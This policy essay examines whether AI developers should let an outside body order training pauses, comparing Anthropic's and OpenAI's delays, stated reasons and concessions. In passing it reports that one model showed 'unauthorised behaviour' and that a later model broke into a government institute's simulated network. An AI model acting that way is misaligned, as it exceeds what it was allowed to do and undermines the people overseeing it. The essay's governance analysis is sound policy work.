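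OpenAI has paused three times, each time after something had gone wrong. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried, and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. In-house decision-making worked well here, since the people who knew the model objected and the company listened. But it depended on managers agreeing with their staff. No outsider had to agree that OpenAI had solved the problem before it went on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which later broke into AISI's simulated network.

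Anthropic's training delay is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei said the company had simply raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has used the delay to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI.

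Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who is critical of Anthropic, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin. The blog also supplies the best evidence that the delay is real. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something. The prospectus cannot show whether the extra weeks made the next model safer.

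The 14-day rule is harder to check because work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. If a team uses a new model to find errors in training data, the corrected data might make the next model both more honest and more capable, so the team could describe the project as safety work or as capabilities work. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing records could review such cases, but Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of them.

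Anthropic has also held back products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause cannot cover everything, because the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Earlier in the year it held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei thinks it lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Holding Mythos back was probably a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay.

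### The reasons companies give

Competition is the reason companies give most often. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it must make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply.

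This is a good reason not to pause alone, but it is a weak objection to a pause authority, which would make every American rival stop too. Chinese developers could continue, but if the American lead over them is six to 12 months, a six-week delay would use up only an eighth to a quarter of it. The same delay would use up half of a three-month lead over another American company. By pausing alone, Anthropic would therefore risk losing ground mainly to competitors that an American law could bind.

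*A general pause would be wrong or impossible.* Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. These are mainly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. If China would refuse to join, the first is also a reason to doubt that a pause is feasible, but it does not show that American companies are unable to pause for a month.

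These reasons also apply much more strongly to a long halt than to a short one. In September Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Someone who believes this can consistently oppose a ten-year ban and support a body that could order a 60-day stop.

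He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The promise may be sincere, but it depends on what the company believes. An outside body would matter most when the company still thought its work was safe and others had good evidence that it was not.

Legal risk explains part of the reluctance. Amodei noted in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, and a joint pause does raise an antitrust problem because it involves an agreement between competitors. But antitrust law is little obstacle to a single company signing a contract that lets METR or another evaluator halt its training after a particular finding, since the contract would require nothing of competitors. No frontier developer appears to have signed such a contract.

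Trade secrets are a fair concern because an authority would need to see how companies train their models. Anthropic's policy lets it remove such details from public reports, but it must still show the complete reports to at least 200 employees and give outside reviewers versions with very few redactions, under a duty of confidentiality. An authority with 20 inspectors would increase that minimum of 200 readers by 10%. Inspectors might later work for a competitor, but so might employees. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to have strict rules for inspectors than to have no inspectors.

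*There is no suitable body.* Anthropic wrote that no well-established organisations or procedures exist even for reviewing its risk reports. That is accurate, but developers are partly responsible. An evaluator needs access to their models to gain experience, and it can gain authority over developers only if they sign a contract or a legislature acts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, make pauses part of SAFA's job.

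### The reasons observers suspect

Critics tend to point first to developers' financial interests. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when he called for the race to slow down. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was reportedly about to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. A company in that position gains a great deal from choosing when to slow down and which products to hold back.

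Tech Trenches goes further and lists warnings that AI companies issued close to a product launch or a fundraising, but admits it cannot prove that anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence of deliberate timing. Anthropic released models in September and November, filed its prospectus in October and listed its shares in November, so almost any warning that autumn would have come within a few weeks of one of these events.

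*Duties to shareholders* became a more plausible reason on 19 November, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. But Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue, so investors who then bought shares would find it hard to complain about a six-week delay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, so they have more freedom to accept a loss than directors of an ordinary company.

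The share price is a poor guide to what investors think of pauses. It rose sharply on the day of the announcement, but funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day regardless of what Amodei wrote. A pause ordered by an outsider could worry investors more than a voluntary one, because the company could not promise them an end date. This does not show that the directors refused to delegate the decision because of shareholders, and the company adopted its policy of keeping the decision in-house before it listed its shares.

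Developers may have kept the decision because of *distrust of outsiders' competence*, though this is hard to document. Anthropic requires its reviewers to know how a model's tests can mislead, which few people do. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 must have made Anthropic warier, and a developer could reasonably conclude that officials would make bad decisions. But developers' own staff miss things too, as OpenAI's did for a week after the Hugging Face attack. An outside body could be a useful second check without being better than the company at everything.

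Another possible motive is to prevent a concentration of power, which is one reason OpenAI's November essay gives for valuing competition. A body that could stop every developer would itself hold a great deal of power, though the essay does not make this argument against such a body.

### What the companies have conceded

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, since Anthropic later delayed its training without waiting for anyone. But "expect" is weaker than "promise", nobody has built a system to verify a rival's pause, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether the condition had been met.

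Anthropic's policy contains a larger concession that has attracted less attention. It recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A pause authority would have a very similar judging role. However, the recommendation is for the industry as a whole, and until such a system exists, two Anthropic executives continue to judge the company's own case.

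Amodei has warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). According to InfoCom, he welcomed the White House Accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. The Accord's outside auditors could not prevent this, because each company's board would still decide what to do about their findings.

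Senior people at several competing companies also endorsed the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and leading researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Their agreement is impressive, but it covers only creating the means to slow or stop AI development. The letter does not call for a pause or name anyone who should be able to order one.

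The signatories' comments show little agreement beyond that. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. Their signatures do not bind their employers.

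Amodei has gone furthest in his November plan for a law, where he accepts that an agency should sometimes overrule a developer but still objects to stopping all developers together. He has offered the power to overrule only through legislation. Anthropic has taken voluntary steps towards several parts of the plan, including embedded evaluators and the waiting period. It could also let its evaluators block a training run while Congress debates the rest, but it has not done so.

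OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. But OpenAI could continue if it believed it still controlled a model, even if an evaluator disagreed.
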